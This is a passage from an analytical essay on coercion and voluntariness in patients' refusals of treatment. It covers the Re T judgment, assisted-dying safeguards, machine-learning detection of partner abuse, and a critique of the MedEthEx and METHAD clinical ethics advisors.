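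The finding about the mother was an inference, because she never gave evidence and Miss T was never able to say what had passed between them. They had almost certainly discussed transfusion, but the mother could have persuaded her daughter without overbearing her will. The inference is still reasonable because much of the other evidence supports it. Miss T had recently told her father that she was not a Witness, she lived in a way the faith condemned, and she twice raised the subject unprompted, both times just after being alone with her mother. It would have been much harder to overrule a baptised Witness with the same mother and the same pneumonia.

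### Long-standing beliefs and irrational fears

*Re T* also protects refusals made for irrational reasons, so irrationality cannot distinguish a religious objection to medicine from a fear of pills. DeGrazia and Millum's account of autonomous action provides a better test, which is whether the person decided, or was able to decide, in the light of his own values. The believer's refusal expresses his values, whereas the frightened man may want above all to live but be unable to act on that wish. His doctor can ask whether he would like to lose the fear, or whether he would accept the drug through a drip. If he agrees to the drip, she no longer needs to decide whether his refusal of the pills was autonomous.

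How long someone has held a belief is evidence, but not proof, of whether it is their own. Most believers got their religion from their parents, and if that counted as undue influence, few religious refusals of treatment would be valid. *Allcard v Skinner*, a Victorian judgment quoted in *Re T*, distinguishes people carried away by their own enthusiasm from those whose enthusiasm results from someone else's undue influence.

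Anorexia is a harder case for this test. A patient may have refused food for years and insist that she values thinness. The BMA gives the usual justification for feeding her against her will, which is that her refusal "springs from the mental disorder" and is not authentically hers. The clinician then has to decide which of her values are her own, and asking her will not settle it. Under English law, the clinician must answer a narrower question, whether the disorder stops her using or weighing the information. If it does, the internal constraint has become incapacity, but if it only makes the decision harder, she keeps the right to decide. Fear, pain or a drug can also either remove capacity or only make a decision harder, depending on how severe its effects are.

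### Not wanting to be a burden

Suppose an elderly woman who depends on her daughter refuses further treatment because she does not want to be a burden. If the daughter has told her every evening that the family cannot go on like this, Donaldson's questions apply directly, and the woman's dependence gives the daughter's words more influence. If the daughter has threatened to stop caring for her, that is coercion. It is also possible that the daughter has said nothing and would be horrified to learn her mother's reason for refusing.

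The wish may then express a value the woman has always held, since people often make sacrifices for their families and nobody calls those choices involuntary. Donaldson's phrase about satisfying someone else needs to be read with this in mind, or it would disqualify every generous decision. The wish may also be a symptom. Wilson Jones, a psychiatrist with long experience of end-of-life care, writes in *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death* (2026) that terminally ill patients can feel an overwhelming sense of being a burden, along with depression and fear of dependency. These feelings can change dramatically even when the physical illness does not. Wilson Jones cites estimates of major depression in terminal illness of 25% to 77%, a range too wide to be much use in assessing any one patient.

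A woman who says "I don't want to be a burden" may be expressing a settled value, may be depressed, or may be under pressure from her daughter. A clinician can begin to distinguish these by asking when she started to feel this way, whether anyone has said it to her, and what she would choose if her care placed no burden on her family. If the decision can wait, the clinician can ask again after treating any depression.

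### When the clinician presses too hard

Staff can exert pressure as well. A doctor who says she will discharge a patient from her care unless he agrees to a test is threatening him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less obvious case, in which a doctor invites her own patient to join a study she runs. He fears that his care will suffer if he declines, though she has said nothing of the kind. If the fear is well founded or she meant to create it, the norm is to treat his consent as invalid. Many would treat it as invalid even if she did nothing to cause the fear, because the relationship is so unequal that his fear is reasonable.

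DeGrazia and Millum discuss a man who refuses chemotherapy for a treatable cancer because of the side effects. His team learns that he is fond of a young doctor who reminds him of the daughter he never had. They send her in, she laughs at his jokes and scolds him a little, and he agrees to treatment because he wants to please her. DeGrazia and Millum think this manipulates and wrongs him, but that his consent is valid, since he had all the information and could still have said no. They think the team may have been justified if the benefit was large enough and no better method was available. But they say this should be rare, because clinicians have biases of their own, patients often know their own interests better, and regular manipulation would damage trust.

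This seems right for a man who is otherwise well. It is less convincing if he is exhausted and in pain, because *Re T* gives us reason to doubt that such a patient "could still have said no". The difference between manipulation and undue influence depends partly on the patient's condition, so the same visit from the same doctor could be manipulation on one day and undue influence a few days later.

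Some influence is unavoidable, because a clinician has to choose some wording to describe risks. In one experiment that DeGrazia and Millum describe, patients in a clinic waiting room watched one of two videos about angioplasty, a procedure to open narrowed arteries. One ended with the statement that 99% of patients have none of the complications, the other with the statement that one in a hundred people have them. When the purpose was only to relieve chest pain, significantly more of those who saw the first video said they would agree to the procedure. A clinician can at least give the figure both ways.

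### Whether poverty or illness can coerce

A patient may refuse a drug because he cannot afford it, even though nobody has threatened him. Anderson and colleagues count lack of money as an external constraint. Philosophers disagree about whether having no decent alternative makes a choice involuntary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky or very unpleasant trial. Some say his consent is involuntary because all his options are bad. But a rich woman whose only hope is a drug with horrible side effects has no decent option either, and her doctor surely does nothing wrong by giving it to her. One reply is that the man's lack of options comes from injustice and the woman's from disease. The entry's counterexample is the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, where American military doctors could permissibly amputate legs to save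 consenting victims, even if negligent builders or American policy had contributed to the injuries.

Another reply is that consent fails only when the proposal itself unfairly takes options away, as a robber's demand does. The trial adds an option, which explains why the man's consent can be valid. But if the researchers gave him the drug whether or not he joined, his decision about the trial would seem more voluntary, so his original decision must have been less than fully voluntary.

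DeGrazia and Millum identify the missing element as independence from another person's will. Their example is a patient with kidney disease who can no longer pay for dialysis and would accept almost any condition to get it, so a lender or researcher can dictate terms to him. He is not coerced and may well end up better off, but he may also be exploited, meaning that the other party uses his desperation to get an unfair share of the benefits. This is the best account of the three because it explains the unease without invalidating the consent he needs to stay alive.

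It does assume that the other party has no duty to help him. If a hospital owes a patient free treatment and a clerk demands payment, the clerk is like the pharmacist who wants a bribe. A refusal for lack of money could therefore result from coercion in one country and misfortune in another. The clinician cannot tell which it is from what the patient says or by examining him. She can usually leave the question open, since in both cases she should look for the money and ask him again. If she finds none, his poverty still does not entitle her to treat him by force.

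### Why coercion is harder to see than incapacity

An assessor can observe most of what matters about capacity in the interview itself, such as whether the patient can follow an explanation. Coercion happens outside the interview, and a coerced patient may understand, reason and communicate perfectly well, and give a rehearsed explanation that contains no contradictions. In *Re T*, the decisive conversations took place at a bedside and in an ambulance, and the staff knew only their timing. The nurse thought it strange that Miss T raised transfusion just after her mother arrived, but tried to calm her and did not pursue the matter, because nobody expected Miss T to need blood.

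The controlling person may also be in the room. If he is interpreting, he controls what the patient and the assessor each hear, and he may invent an answer such as "she says she is happy with the decision". Even alone with a doctor, a patient has reasons to keep quiet. *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence* (Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2026) lists fear, stigma, concern for safety and financial dependence on the abuser among the reasons why victims do not disclose. The patient may also be punished at home if the controlling person learns what she said. A patient who is being coerced may therefore answer "no" when asked "Is anyone pressuring you?"

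These difficulties explain why doctors disliked the guidance in *Re T*. At the time, The Independent reported the complaint that doctors were "suddenly being asked to take on an investigative rather than a caring role", with no indication of how far they should go.

### What assessors can do

The basic step is to see the patient alone, with a professional interpreter if needed. A clinician may need a pretext, such as a physical examination, to get a relative out of the room. She can then ask how the patient came to the decision, who else has a view on it, and what would happen at home if the patient chose differently. A second conversation on another day, or when the relative is not visiting, shows whether the patient's answer has changed.

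Information from people other than the patient, called collateral history, supplies some of what the interview cannot. A family doctor may know that the patient said the opposite a month ago. Miss T's father told the court that she would rather accept blood than die, her boyfriend supported him, and the judge relied on this. But the father emphatically rejected his former wife's faith, and relatives who report pressure by others may be applying pressure themselves. Asking relatives can also alert the person who is pressuring the patient. Lord Donaldson advised going to court at once when a refusal threatens the patient's life and doctors have real doubts about its validity.

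Researchers have developed questionnaires to measure pressure on patients. The MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale uses a few statements about admission to a psychiatric hospital, such as that coming in was the patient's own idea. The Decision Making Control Instrument covers particular decisions about treatment or research. Both measure how controlled people feel, which is useful to know but can differ from how controlled they are. A woman whose husband has shaped her opinions for twenty years may feel entirely free, and a woman who is afraid of her husband may give the answers he would want. Neither questionnaire has an agreed score at which consent stops being valid, so they are better suited to comparing groups of patients than to deciding whether one patient's refusal should stand.

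### Checks for pressure in assisted-dying law

These checks matter more in assisted dying because a mistaken approval is irreversible. The availability of assisted dying also gives patients another choice they can be pressured into. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1992 that not offering voluntary euthanasia could increase some patients' autonomy by freeing them from family pressure to choose it.

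Assisted dying remains illegal in England and Wales. MPs rejected the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill at its second reading on 11 September 2026 (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*). The vote was 286 to 270 (Hits Radio, *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*). An earlier Bill, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill resources* describes as essentially identical, got no further than the House of Lords in April. Jersey's parliament has adopted its own assisted dying law, which was awaiting Royal Assent in June.

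The English proposals are still a useful guide to what legislators ask of doctors. Two doctors and an expert panel would have had to approve each request. The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that, under the earlier Bill, both doctors needed specific training in assessing capacity, coercion and domestic abuse, and the second could assess the patient only after a seven-day reflection period. According to Hill Dickinson's *House of Lords publishes report on Assisted Dying Bill*, clause 34 made it an offence to induce a declaration by dishonesty, coercion or pressure, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The offence might deter a greedy relative, but it would be difficult to prosecute after an assisted death because the patient, who is the main witness, would be dead.

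The safeguard MPs were voting on relied on doctors recognising pressure, and there was little evidence of how well they could. In October 2025 the government was asked in Parliament whether it would assess how accurately doctors detect coercion. Merron (2025), answering as a health minister in *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, replied that the bill was not government legislation and that detailed work, including guidance, would follow if it became law.

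In *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill CLADD briefing June 2026*, Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman (2026) took no position on whether assisted dying should be legal, but they thought the Bill badly designed. In their view, the panel was needlessly complicated for clear cases and lacked the powers and expertise for complex ones. Professionals from different disciplines would confer too late, and those already caring for the patient could not sit on the panel. This could make pressure harder to detect, because a community nurse who has visited the house for months may have seen things that two assessing doctors would not. Owen and colleagues also noted that the Bill did not rule out a relative or friend acting as the patient's independent advocate, which could leave someone who controls the patient responsible for protecting them.

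A better capacity test would not close this gap, whether a psychiatrist or software conducted it. The euthanasia campaigner Philip Nitschke has proposed using software for the test.

### Detecting abuse from health records

Clinicians detect only a small part of the abuse that surveys suggest occurs. *The association between older adult abuse and emergency department attendance* cites estimates that 10% of people over 65 experience some form of abuse, which can include forcing them to change a will or sign documents. Yet *Detecting Elder Abuse in an Italian Emergency Department* reports 67 cases in six years at a university hospital, about 11 a year. Staff had identified every case through suspicion and a special alert, and searches of diagnostic codes and forensic records found no others. This is a problem for training software on diagnostic codes, because the records contained only what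 clinicians had already noticed.

Gu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem for partner violence. They matched 841 women who had enrolled at an American hospital's domestic abuse centre with 5,212 demographically similar female patients who had no diagnosis of abuse. One model used structured data such as diagnoses and prescriptions, another used clinical notes, and a third used both. The team trained the models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest.

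The combined model reached an AUC of 0.88, meaning it would score a randomly chosen woman from the abuse group higher than one from the comparison group roughly 88% of the time. Its AUC was 0.82 for patients at a second hospital in the same network and 0.84 for women who had a diagnosis of abuse but had not gone to the centre. The model based on structured data associated mental illness, chest pain, painkiller use and frequent imaging of the arms with a higher likelihood of abuse, and regular cancer screening with a lower likelihood.

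In a later group of patients, the combined model flagged 80.6% before they first sought help, with an average lead of 3.7 years. This result needs some caution because the model made a new prediction each day a woman had contact with the hospital. A woman with many visits therefore had many chances to be flagged, and an early flag may have been luck. The team had also labelled all of these women's earlier visits as cases, including any that came before the abuse began.

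At the threshold the team chose, sensitivity and specificity were both above 73%. If 100 of 1,000 women at a clinic were being abused, then at 73% on both measures the model would flag 73 of them and 243 of the other 900. Fewer than one in four flagged women would be a victim. Gu and colleagues warn that a false alarm can distress a patient and harm her relationship with her clinician. A flag could do more harm than that if a violent partner read it in her records.

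The score is still useful as a prompt. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) says in *AI tool predicts patients at risk of intimate partner violence* that the goal is "never to force disclosure" but to help clinicians talk to patients supportively and connect them with help. In *Artificial intelligence in intimate partner violence risk pathways*, Bailo, Nittari and colleagues (2026) similarly see such methods as a way to help institutions recognise and act on scattered signs of escalation, not to predict individual killings.

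Even a perfectly accurate score would not show that a particular decision was coerced, because it describes a person's circumstances over months or years, whereas coercion concerns one choice and the reason for it. In the BMA's example, a young woman asks for a termination with her partner beside her. He may be violent, and she may still want the termination for her own reasons, perhaps because of his violence. A doctor who treated a high score as proof of coercion and refused her request would be taking the decision away from a woman who already has too little control over her life. A high score is a reason for the doctor to see her alone and ask whether the choice is her own.

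A low score does not rule out coercion either. The records will not show a threat that a partner first made yesterday, and a model of partner violence is not designed to detect pressure from a parent. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that their data underrepresent women who are reluctant to disclose abuse or seek help, and these are the patients whose silence a doctor is most likely to mistake for agreement.

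## Ethics advisors that take the clinician's judgement as input

MedEthEx (2006) and METHAD (2022) advise a clinician on what to do, based on her answers to set questions about the patient. They therefore work from what she already believes, unlike the models that flag partner violence, which are meant to detect something she may not know. MedEthEx and METHAD are research prototypes, and neither got beyond written cases. They are worth studying closely because their designers explained them in enough detail for a reader to change one answer and follow its effect on the advice.

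### How MedEthEx scores a refusal

MedEthEx covers only the dilemma in the antibiotic case, which is whether to accept a competent adult's refusal as final or try again to change his mind. Anderson and colleagues score both actions on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction, with 0 if the action neither violates nor satisfies the duty.

For non-maleficence, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the clinician could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm. The beneficence scores work the same way for large and small improvements in the patient's quality of life. In the antibiotic case, trying again scores +2 on both duties and accepting the refusal scores −2 on both.

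Respect for autonomy takes only three of the five possible values. Trying again always scores −1, because the clinician does not go along with the patient's wishes. Accepting scores +2 if she "believes that the patient's decision is fully autonomous" and +1 if she believes it isn't. A score of −2 would mean treating him by force, which the dilemma rules out, and 0 would mean his autonomy was not at stake.

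The autonomy score therefore records the clinician's opinion of the patient. Her estimates of harm and benefit are also opinions, but a colleague could check those without meeting him, using what doctors know about the infection and the drug, whereas checking the autonomy score requires talking to him.

The clinician answers a sequence of questions for each duty, and her answers determine a score, so she doesn't have to know the scale. For autonomy, the questions are whether the patient understands the likely consequences of going without treatment, whether he is free enough of external constraints, and whether he is free enough of internal ones. Three satisfactory answers give +2. If she is unsure, the sequence can end in a request for more information instead of a score, and she has to go back to the patient.

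That is a sensible way to handle doubt, but it gives the clinician no way to record partial confidence. JEREMY, an earlier program by the same team, added up the pleasure and displeasure an action would cause, and let users rate each effect as very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. MedEthEx has no such setting for autonomy, so a clinician who is 70% sure that the man is acting from conviction must choose +2 or +1, or keep asking.

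Anderson and colleagues deliberately made their program depend on the user. They point out that getting the necessary data is a problem for AI in general, and that a program which only advises can prompt a person to supply it.

### The rule and the cases behind it

The team trained MedEthEx on four cases. The first is the religious refusal of the antibiotic, which the doctor should accept. In the second, a patient has a virus that must run its course. He has heard false rumours about the safety of a medicine that would ease some symptoms, so he refuses it. His decision is not fully autonomous, but the doctor should accept it because so little is at stake.

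In the other two cases the doctor should try again. One patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The other has a large benign growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery, and his doctor is convinced that he is refusing because of depression.

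Anderson and colleagues then used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical conditions that hold for every correct example and no incorrect one. They made the incorrect examples by swapping the two actions in each case. The program subtracts the second action's score from the first's on each duty. It learned four clauses, and the first action is preferable if its three differences reach all the minimums in any one row.

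| Clause | Non-maleficence, at least | Beneficence, at least | Autonomy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

No difference can be lower than −4, so a minimum of −4 is always met. In words, the clinician should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in his quality of life. Otherwise she should accept the refusal.

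Anderson and colleagues take this as support for Ross's view that preventing harm matters more than doing good, but the support is rather weak because the result follows from how the team scored two cases. The symptom medicine offers some benefit and prevents no harm, and the ethicists accept the patient's refusal. The chemotherapy offers some benefit and also prevents some harm, and the ethicists would try again to change the patient's mind. Any rule that fits both verdicts has to give harm a special role. The verdicts came from the published views of Buchanan and Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team describes as reflecting a general consensus.

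The cancer patient is an odd example for MedEthEx, which assumes that patients are competent. A man who ignores clear evidence and believes he is free of cancer would probably fail the appreciation test for capacity, in which case the decision may not be his to make. In the surgery case, the doctor should also find out whether depression has affected her patient's capacity. Another conversation is a good idea in both cases, but it can't replace a capacity assessment, which MedEthEx has no way of recommending.

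### Changing one answer

For the religious refusal of the antibiotic, subtracting the scores for trying again from the scores for accepting the refusal gives −4 for non-maleficence, −4 for beneficence and +3 for autonomy. These differences satisfy clause 1, so the advice is to accept the refusal.

Now suppose the clinician decides that panic, not faith, is behind the same man's refusal, and changes only her answer about internal constraints. Accepting now scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2, so the difference falls from 3 to 2 and clause 1 no longer applies. Clauses 2 and 3 fail on non-maleficence, and clause 4 fails on beneficence. With the actions reversed, the differences are +4, +4 and −2, which satisfy clause 3. The advice is now to try again, although the infection, the drug and the prognosis are the same.

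The published clauses also show how often this happens. If the refusal is fully autonomous, clause 1 always applies, and the advice is to accept the refusal, whatever the harm and benefit. The next table gives the advice when the clinician answers that the refusal is less than fully autonomous. The table is derived from Anderson and colleagues' clauses and does not appear in their paper. It assumes that harm and benefit each have three levels, the lowest of which is 0. Having three levels of each is consistent with their total of 18 possible cases (three levels of harm × three of benefit × two of autonomy).

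| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| **Some harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| **Severe harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The autonomy answer therefore determines the advice in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two, the treatment would prevent no harm and bring at most a modest benefit, and the autonomy answer makes no difference. In every serious case, the clinician in effect determines the advice when she answers the three questions about the patient's mind and circumstances.

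The man could die if the clinician mistakes his panic for faith, whereas mistaking his faith for panic would only lead to an unwelcome conversation. So when a life is at stake, a clinician who is unsure but has to choose should enter +1.

### What a single score leaves out

A misunderstanding, severe pain and a threat from a relative all produce the same score of +1, although they need different responses. Suppose the man's brother has threatened to evict him if he takes the antibiotic. The clinician correctly reports an external constraint, and the advice is to try again to change the man's mind. But he may already want the drug, and arguing with him in front of his brother would put him under pressure from both of them. She should instead see him alone and help him find somewhere safe to stay.

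MedEthEx gives worse advice when less is at stake. If the brother's threat concerned the medicine for viral symptoms, the case would have the same scores as that of the patient who believed the rumours. MedEthEx would then advise accepting the patient's decision, contrary to the BMA's advice on coerced decisions. The rule makes no exception for coercion because none of the four training cases involved a threat.

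A lack of money also counts as an external constraint, so the program would advise the clinician to persuade a patient who can't afford the drug, even though what he needs is money.

These faults would be easy to fix because the program collects the clinician's answers separately and could give different advice for each. That would make it a better checklist, but the clinician would still have to discover the threat.

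### How METHAD weighs its inputs

Meier and colleagues built METHAD at the Technical University of Munich to advise on more than one kind of dilemma. It covers decisions about whether to start, continue or withdraw a treatment, including for children and for patients who cannot decide for themselves. The user answers up to twenty questions about the patient's health, the likely effects of the treatment and the patient's wishes. METHAD then returns a number between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour).

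METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 concepts, or nodes, joined by 54 weighted connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others for the principles of beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. A rise in one node raises the nodes it connects to positively and lowers those it connects to negatively.

At each step, every node multiplies the values reaching it by the weights of their connections and adds the results. An S-shaped function then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, and the node passes this value on. The calculation repeats until the values settle.

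A single node is enough to show what the capacity rating can do. The numbers in this example are invented, and it leaves out the nodes that lie between capacity and the recommendation in METHAD. A patient refuses a treatment with an expected benefit of 0.9 and a risk of harm of 0.1. Benefit has a weight of +2 and risk a weight of −1. Capacity has a weight of −3, because a capable patient's refusal counts against treating him. With the logistic function as the S-shaped curve:

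total = (2 × 0.9) − (1 × 0.1) − (3 × capacity) = 1.7 − (3 × capacity)

output = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

| Capacity rating (invented value) | Total | Output | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not capable (0) | 1.7 | 0.85 | Treat |
| Marginally capable (1/3) | 0.7 | 0.67 | Treat |
| Moderately capable (2/3) | −0.3 | 0.43 | Do not treat |
| Fully capable (1) | −1.3 | 0.21 | Do not treat |

The advice changes at 0.5, the threshold Meier and colleagues used. Two clinicians who disagreed only about whether the patient was marginally or moderately capable would receive opposite advice.

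### Training on committee decisions

Meier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to set the weights. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights and keeps the ones whose recommendations come closest to the right answers. It combines these into new sets, makes occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the results stop improving. *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022) describes the technical details.

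To teach their algorithm the right answers, Meier and colleagues used 69 cases from published casebooks, all of the kind that come before clinical ethics committees. Where a book gave no solution, the team's own ethicists stated what a committee would most likely decide. The team also added copies of cases with one value altered, so that the algorithm could learn which factors made a difference. They rejected court judgments as a source because judges consider factors that don't matter to medical ethics, and opinion surveys because a survey cannot convey the detail of a real case.

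METHAD is therefore a model of what ethics committees tend to say, and Meier and colleagues don't claim that such committees are always right.

### The four-step capacity rating

METHAD's interface lets the user rate the patient as fully, moderately, marginally or not capable. Meier and colleagues added the two middle ratings to the usual yes-or-no finding because many patients who lack capacity can still express preferences that deserve some weight. They describe the scale as experimental.

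If the user rates capacity as impaired, METHAD also takes account of the advance directive and the surrogate. The user must then judge how closely the directive fits the present decision and how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes. A clinician who has met the surrogate only once might find that second judgement at least as hard as judging capacity.

The graded scale resembles the measure of autonomy that Fogal and Schwan proposed. Even if Hansel and Gretel had the same capacity rating, METHAD could recommend treating only Hansel because of the difference in expected benefit. As with Fogal and Schwan's proposal, the danger is that a large enough benefit can outweigh a fairly capable patient's refusal.

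Another weakness of the scale is that a doctor's uncertainty can look like partial capacity. METHAD has separate questions about how large the benefits and harms of treatment would be and how likely they are, but for capacity, Meier and colleagues describe only the rating. Suppose a patient is either fully capable or not capable, and his doctor cannot tell whether his calm answers show full understanding or a well-rehearsed delusion. She may well choose "moderately capable" as a compromise, and the program would then treat him as partly capable.

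Staff can enter the values alone or with the patient, and Meier and colleagues designed the interface so that people without medical training can use it. They particularly want patients to help answer questions about their own preferences, such as whether they would rather live longer or live better. They also suggest that METHAD could give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases too minor for an ethics committee. That seems unwise without a clinician present, because a relative who filled in the form could be rating the capacity of someone he was pressuring.

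### No question about coercion

Meier and colleagues describe METHAD's inputs for autonomy as the patient's capacity, age, advance directive and surrogate. They don't describe an input for pressure from other people, and METHAD assumes that the patient is free from constraints. MedEthEx includes a question about constraints but assumes that the patient has capacity.

The man whose brother has threatened to evict him is a fully capable adult who has refused treatment, so accurate answers point towards leaving him untreated. A clinician who knew about the threat would have nowhere to enter it. She could lower his capacity rating to make the program discount his refusal, but the rating would be false, and it would also make the program count the surrogate's opinion. Surrogates are usually the next of kin, so the surrogate might well be the brother.

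Meier and colleagues discuss this type of problem in general terms, as omitted-variable bias. In their example, a version of METHAD without a question about whether treatment reduces quality of life would learn to recommend an extra year of life in excruciating pain. They say that only larger clinical trials will show whether the program needs more inputs. Adding a node for coercion would be simple, since the map is designed for such changes, but training it would require cases in which a competent patient was under pressure, with enough detail to show what an ethics committee would advise. Even then, METHAD could only recommend for or against treatment, so it could not give the most useful advice, which is to speak to the patient alone.

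### How well METHAD agreed with ethicists

Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits and ten models for each split. METHAD's output was on the same side of 0.5 as the answers from the textbooks and the team's ethicists 75% of the time on test cases and 92% of the time on training cases.

Agreement was highest for patients' refusals of treatment, at 92%, and fell to 60% for requests for futile treatment and 27% for mental health cases. There were only three mental health cases, and the results for them varied widely between models. The team had hardly tested METHAD on the patients whose capacity is most often in doubt, so the 27% figure is no basis for saying that the program handles psychiatric cases badly.

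The 75% also doesn't account for errors in judging capacity. Meier and colleagues worked out the input values from written cases, and a casebook usually states whether the patient has capacity. On a ward, the clinician would have to judge that, and clinicians miss more than half of the patients who lack it. The figure therefore measures how well METHAD weighs the facts once someone has established them. Its agreement with a well-informed committee would probably be lower in practice.

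### The bias towards treating competent refusers

In early runs, METHAD's scores were seriously wrong for competent patients who refused highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood. The scores for treating them against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high.

Meier and colleagues traced this to the training cases. A treatment with large benefits and few risks was nearly always the right choice in them, and too few cases had a refusal that outweighed those advantages. The invented example above reproduces the fault if the weight on benefit is 4 instead of 2. The total for a fully capable patient then rises to 0.5 and the output to 0.62, so the advice is to treat him by force.

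The team added more variations in which autonomy decided the outcome. In one of their later examples, a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. METHAD's score rises steeply at first because of the medical benefit, then falls as the patient's capacity takes effect, and ends up favouring not treating.

This corrected the behaviour in such cases, but the right to refuse remained a learned tendency, which another set of training cases, or a treatment with a larger benefit than any in the casebooks, could weaken again. MedEthEx is better on this point, because clause 1 protects a fully autonomous refusal however much harm will follow. Meier and colleagues considered explicit rules of this kind but decided against them, because rules allow only true or false while ethics discussions need finer distinctions. That is a good reason to use weights in most cases, but a competent adult's right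 to refuse is supposed to hold whatever the benefits. The safest way to build that into a program is to write it as a rule and use weights for everything else.

Even then, the protection would depend on the rating. A patient whom the clinician wrongly called marginally capable would fall outside it.

### What the commentators objected to

Of bioethicists' many responses to METHAD, the objection most relevant to capacity comes from Coin and Dubljević (2022). *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* argues that many of METHAD's inputs are subjective, so its advice will vary with the person using it. Meier and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that some features of a case are open to interpretation and that whoever enters the data therefore also has a duty to avoid bias. But clinicians may still disagree despite this duty, since even the experienced assessors at the Maudsley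 sometimes disagreed about the same transcript.

Coin and Dubljević also say that a single user should not set the inputs. For example, two people could rate the patient separately, and the program could give advice only if both sets of answers led to the same result. Coin and Dubljević's own alternative scores the person, the action and the consequences separately, with a zero for missing information. This usefully records what is unknown, but somebody still has to supply the other scores.

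Coin and Dubljević also complain that METHAD leans towards intervention. It has no neutral point, since any score of 0.5 or above counts as approval. An output of exactly 0.5 must be rare, so this matters less than the fact that 0.49 and 0.51 count as opposite verdicts when both mean that the case is close. Meier and colleagues in effect answer this in their original paper, where they say that the number is there to mark borderline cases for greater scrutiny. Coin and Dubljević have a stronger argument that METHAD gives outcomes too much weight, because it counts them under both beneficence and non-maleficence while leaving fairness out. METHAD's early bias towards treating competent patients who refused treatment is consistent with this.

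Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, are more sympathetic. They think METHAD could make ethical decisions more transparent, because people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing what produced them. If a committee rejects the program's advice, its members can look at the program's weights, see that they put more emphasis on the patient's welfare than the program did, and explain why.

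They doubt that METHAD could make decisions more accurate. Software can outperform radiologists at finding lung cancer because its training includes scans where radiologists saw nothing but later evidence revealed a tumour. METHAD has no such evidence to learn from, only the committees' verdicts, so at best it can match them. That could still help when there is no time to convene a committee, and pooling many committees' decisions might cancel out some individual errors. But the training cases were mostly easy, and it isn't clear that the same trade-offs apply to hard ones, such as whether to put a child through months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

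Other critics thought the project was misconceived. In the title of their commentary, Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou called it a technically sweet solution to a non-problem. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *Ethical Algorithmic Advice*, gave reasons for caution, including the worry that clinicians who take such advice will not develop the ethical sensitivity that comes from struggling with difficult cases.

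Meier and colleagues replied to the commentaries later the same year in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they separated concrete criticisms of how they had developed METHAD from the general question of whether anyone should use such systems. They had already been cautious on the second point in their original paper, where they proposed METHAD as a support for human judgement and a teaching aid, ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future, and asked for a way to override or appeal its decisions. These limits address the fear that a machine will make the decision, but not the possibility that a clinician will enter a poor judgement and get it back as a precise-looking number.

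### What the wider debate overlooked

That possibility received almost no attention at the time. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the arguments in 44 publications, only one of which rested on empirical research. Most discussed either METHAD or the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed program that would estimate what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. METHAD was the only one of the five tools in these papers that anybody had built. Benzinger and colleagues note that MedEthEx never passed the testing stage.

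Supporters hoped such tools would reduce stress on surrogates and clinicians and bring ethical support to small hospitals and general practices. Opponents feared the tools would reproduce existing biases, miss the context of a case and weaken clinicians' skills. Sauerbrei and colleagues thought ethical deliberation was "unlikely to be successfully reduced to a set of equations".

Benzinger and colleagues were surprised to find almost no discussion in this literature of how people and machines work together, which is a central topic in the literature on diagnostic software. This is a serious gap for MedEthEx and METHAD, since all their information about the patient comes from the person who enters it. A useful study would give several clinicians the same recorded interview, ask each to fill in the form, and compare their answers and the resulting advice.

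According to the review, it is also hard to judge whether any such tool helps. Ethicists have not agreed on how to measure the quality of ordinary ethics consultation, so there is no established standard for comparing a program with it.

A human consultant would probably question what the clinician tells her, whereas METHAD would accept the clinician's rating. If a doctor says that a patient is refusing treatment for religious reasons, an experienced ethicist may ask how long the patient has held the belief and whether his family was present when he said so. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman suggests that hospitals may stop employing clinical ethicists if they can buy an ethics program off the shelf, most likely at smaller hospitals that have no full-time ethicist now. Clinicians at those hospitals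 are also the least likely to have a colleague who will challenge their answers.

### After METHAD

No successor to METHAD has appeared. Meier, Hein and colleagues still describe the original 69 cases and the same results on the project's website, *METHAD*. The lead author compares METHAD with chatbots in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026).

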